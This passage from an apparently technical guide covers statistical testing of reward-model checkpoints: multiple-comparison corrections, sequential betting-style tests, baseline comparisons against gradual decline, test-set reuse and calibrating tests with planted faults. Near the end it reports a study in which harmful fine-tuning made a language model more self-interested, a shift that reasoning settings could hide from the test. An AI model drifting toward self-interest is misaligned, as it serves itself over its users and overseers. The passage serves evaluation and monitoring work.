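Multiplying the margin by 1 − 2η, where η is the label error rate, corrects for label errors. A margin of 1.2 points restores the 5% limit but raises the number of labels needed from 155 to about 430. The team should estimate η on the high side, because an estimate that is too low lets bad checkpoints pass.

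### Testing many subsets

The 5% level limits the chance of a false alarm in each test separately. If the team tests 20 separate subsets and the checkpoint hasn't changed in any of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. With the 49 scenarios in the RMB set by Zhou and colleagues, the chance would be 92%.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% by the number of tests. *PRISM* does this for its five comparisons, testing each at 1%. With 20 subsets, each test has to reach the 0.25% level, which takes about 1.9 times as many pairs per subset for the same power. Holm's method, which *NOLLI* uses, gives the same protection with less loss of power. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 5%/20, the next with 5%/19 and so on, stopping at the first that isn't small enough.

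If a checkpoint must pass a non-inferiority test in every subset, no correction for multiple comparisons is necessary, because a checkpoint that is bad in one subset has at most a 5% chance of passing there. But good checkpoints rarely pass every test either. With 80% power in each of 20 subsets, an unchanged checkpoint would pass all of them only 1% of the time.

The team should therefore reserve this requirement for a few subsets. Safety is an obvious choice if a small fall there would do serious harm. The requirement should also cover the domains that the next training run will emphasise, given PPE's finding about weak categories, and any domain whose training data has just changed. A wider margin reduces the number of pairs and labels needed. At 10% disagreement, ruling out a 5-point loss takes about 250 pairs and 25 labels per subset, though hard subsets usually have more disagreement.

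The other subsets can serve as a screen. If one shows a significant fall, the team draws fresh pairs from that subset and tests again. The pairs must be fresh because the team picked the subset based on its first result. Even without further correction, the chance that an unchanged checkpoint fails both tests in any of 20 subsets is below 5%. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) also lets auditors search for weak subgroups that nobody specified beforehand, while still limiting false alarms.

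### Stopping early

Labels usually arrive in batches, and the team will want to look at the results before all of them are in. But if the team runs an ordinary test at the 5% level after each fifth of the labels and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 14%.

*Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) uses a test that remains valid no matter how often anyone checks the results. The test works like a series of bets against the hypothesis that the checkpoint is bad. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1, and the bets are set up so that this wealth can't grow on average if the hypothesis is true. In that case, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, so the team can reject the hypothesis at the 5% level as soon as the wealth reaches 20.

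In the running example, a 2-point loss means that the new checkpoint is right on 40% of disagreement pairs. The team draws these pairs in random order and updates its wealth after each label:

- If the new checkpoint is right, multiply by 0.5/0.4, or 1.25.
- If the old checkpoint is right, multiply by 0.5/0.6, or 0.83.

At a true share of 40%, the average multiplier is 0.4 × 1.25 + 0.6 × 0.83, which is 1. At a lower share, wealth shrinks on average. Here is how a test might go, with invented labels:

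| Labels so far | New right | Old right | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 12 | 0.67 |
| 40 | 19 | 21 | 1.5 |
| 60 | 30 | 30 | 3.4 |
| 80 | 41 | 39 | 7.7 |
| 100 | 52 | 48 | 17.3 |
| 101 | 53 | 48 | 21.7 |

The checkpoint passes at the 101st label, 54 fewer than the fixed plan needs. The team also runs a second bet in the other direction so that it can fail a checkpoint early, multiplying by 0.3/0.4 when the new checkpoint is right and by 0.7/0.6 when the old one is.

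On average, this test passes an equally good checkpoint after about 150 labels, barely fewer than the fixed plan's 155, but it passes a checkpoint with a 2-point gain after about 50. Some individual tests run well past 155 labels, so the team should set a maximum number of labels in advance and treat a test that reaches it as undecided.

The 40% threshold depends on the disagreement rate, d. If the team has only estimated d, it should use the upper end of the interval, which gives a slightly higher threshold. Annotators tend to finish easy pairs first, so the team should enter labels in the random order in which it drew the pairs, even if that means waiting for a slow label.

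Zhou, Xie and Liu's full method, SOLD, adds an LLM judge that corrects the estimate and helps to choose which cases to label. They found that a common rule for fixed budgets, labelling few of the cases where the judge is confident, can work badly in a sequential test. If the judge is 99% sure and one of the few human labels contradicts it, that label gets a very large weight, so the bettor has to keep every bet small enough to survive such a contradiction, even if none occurs. In their experiments, the test needed more labels under this rule as the judge's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%. SOLD labels these cases more often and needed fewer labels in total than any other method they tried.

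*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) takes a Bayesian approach, which suits a team that mainly wants a precise estimate. Checking results early doesn't invalidate the estimate, but the method doesn't guarantee a limit on false alarms.

### Small losses that add up

Suppose each of ten successive checkpoints is half a point less accurate than the one before. Accuracy falls from 80% to 75%, yet an ordinary two-sided test on 1,550 pairs would flag each loss only about 9% of the time. The non-inferiority test doesn't prevent this decline, because each half-point loss is within its 2-point margin. In principle, ten such tests allow a total loss of 20 points.

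The team can prevent this by also comparing each new checkpoint with a fixed older one. After ten steps, the loss against that baseline is 5 points. The two checkpoints will disagree on more pairs than consecutive checkpoints do, but even if they disagree on 25% of pairs, a test on 1,550 pairs would detect the loss about 98% of the time. If all the tests used the same pool, the stored labels already cover this comparison.

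Showing that the total loss is below 2 points takes more pairs, about 3,860 at 25% disagreement, so the team might run that test only every few releases.

A good baseline is the last checkpoint that produced a satisfactory language model in a full training run. The team should keep that checkpoint's weights as well as its scores, because the baseline will have to be run on new pairs when the test set changes. The team should replace the baseline only after another successful training run, since replacing it after every pass would bring back the original problem.

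### Reusing a test set

A test set becomes less reliable as the team makes decisions with it. Suppose developers try 20 candidate checkpoints, all as accurate as the old one, on the same 1,000 pairs, and each measured difference has a standard error of 1 point. If those errors are independent, the best candidate will look about 1.9 points better than the old checkpoint on average. Retesting it on the same pairs will show the same gain, so the team needs fresh pairs, which on average will show no gain.

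Developers may have fitted their reward models to the first version of RewardBench, a public benchmark. Malik and colleagues found that scores on it agreed less with scores on RewardBench 2 for other developers' models than for models they had trained themselves without tuning them to the new benchmark. Frick and colleagues found that among top reward models, a higher RewardBench score went with worse training results.

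The simplest protection against overfitting to the test set is to keep two sets. Developers can use one as often as they like to choose between candidates, and the team uses the other only to decide on the final candidate. The second set still becomes less reliable with repeated use, so the team should record each use and replace some of the pairs on a schedule. Waiting for proof of overfitting takes too long, because with 1,000 old pairs and 1,000 fresh ones, the team could reliably detect it only if the gain on the old pairs exceeded the gain on the fresh ones by about 4 points.

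New pairs also keep the test current. Frick and colleagues point out that they can collect new votes from Chatbot Arena at any time to include newer models and reflect changing tastes. For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues checked their prompts for overlap with 20 common tests. A reward model team should also check new pairs for overlap with its training data. When the team changes the test set, it has to run the old checkpoint, the new one and the baseline on the new pairs, or it may mistake a harder test for a worse model.

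### Checking the test itself

A fault in the test can look like a change in the model. Two papers from autumn 2026 address this by checking the test the way laboratory instruments are checked. It should read zero when nothing has changed and detect a fault of known size.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) tested whether methods for running language models faster make their answers worse. In the first null test, the unmodified model answered 220 prompts twice, and an LLM judge rated every answer from 1 to 7. The average difference between the two runs was −0.05, with a 95% interval from −0.18 to +0.08. A second null test used a speed-up method that provably leaves the distribution of answers unchanged, apart from rounding. Since this method uses much more code than an ordinary run, any difference points to a bug, and the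 test exposed two during development.

Kaplan also included two methods that had done damage in earlier tests. The judge detected both losses and ranked them correctly, but they were about twice as large as predicted, partly because the new prompts included harder problems. For methods that seemed harmless, Kaplan required the 90% interval to lie within 0.3 rating points of zero, a bound chosen before the test.

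A reward model that outputs a number should rank almost every pair the same way each time, so running the same checkpoint twice mainly tests the software. If the two runs disagree on more than a few near-ties, something is wrong, such as a different prompt format or a mix-up in the order of responses. To check the statistics, the team can take the pairs on which two checkpoints disagreed in a real comparison and toss a coin for each to decide which checkpoint to count as correct. If the team repeats this 1,000 times, a two-sided test at the 5% level should show a significant change in no more than about 5% of the repetitions.

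Training two checkpoints on the same data with different random seeds is also worthwhile. The difference in their accuracy shows how much accuracy varies between training runs, which the standard error over pairs doesn't include.

The team can plant a fault without training anything. It can take a checkpoint that is 80% accurate on the labelled pairs, then reverse each correct ranking with probability 7.5% and each incorrect one with probability 20%. On average, this creates 10% disagreement with the original checkpoint and a 2-point loss in accuracy. If the team repeats this many times on 1,960 pairs, the test for a change should detect the loss about 80% of the time. This checks everything after scoring. To check the whole process, the team needs a damaged checkpoint, such as one trained with some of its labels swapped.

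Planted faults should include some that affect only one domain. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned two small language models on medical advice in which a known share of the answers was subtly harmful, then tested for changes in their wider behaviour. In the null tests, 2 of 40 intervals excluded zero on questions about self-interest, in line with expectations. The harmful training made one model clearly more self-interested, but in a preliminary run the overall score across seven kinds of behaviour had not changed.

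The same study found that a model's settings can hide a fault. When one of the models reasoned before answering, training data that was 75% harmful caused no detectable change in self-interest. With reasoning switched off, the same model gave the acceptable answer 30 percentage points less often. A team whose reward model can reason before judging should test it with the settings it will use in training, and again if the team later shortens the reasoning to save money.
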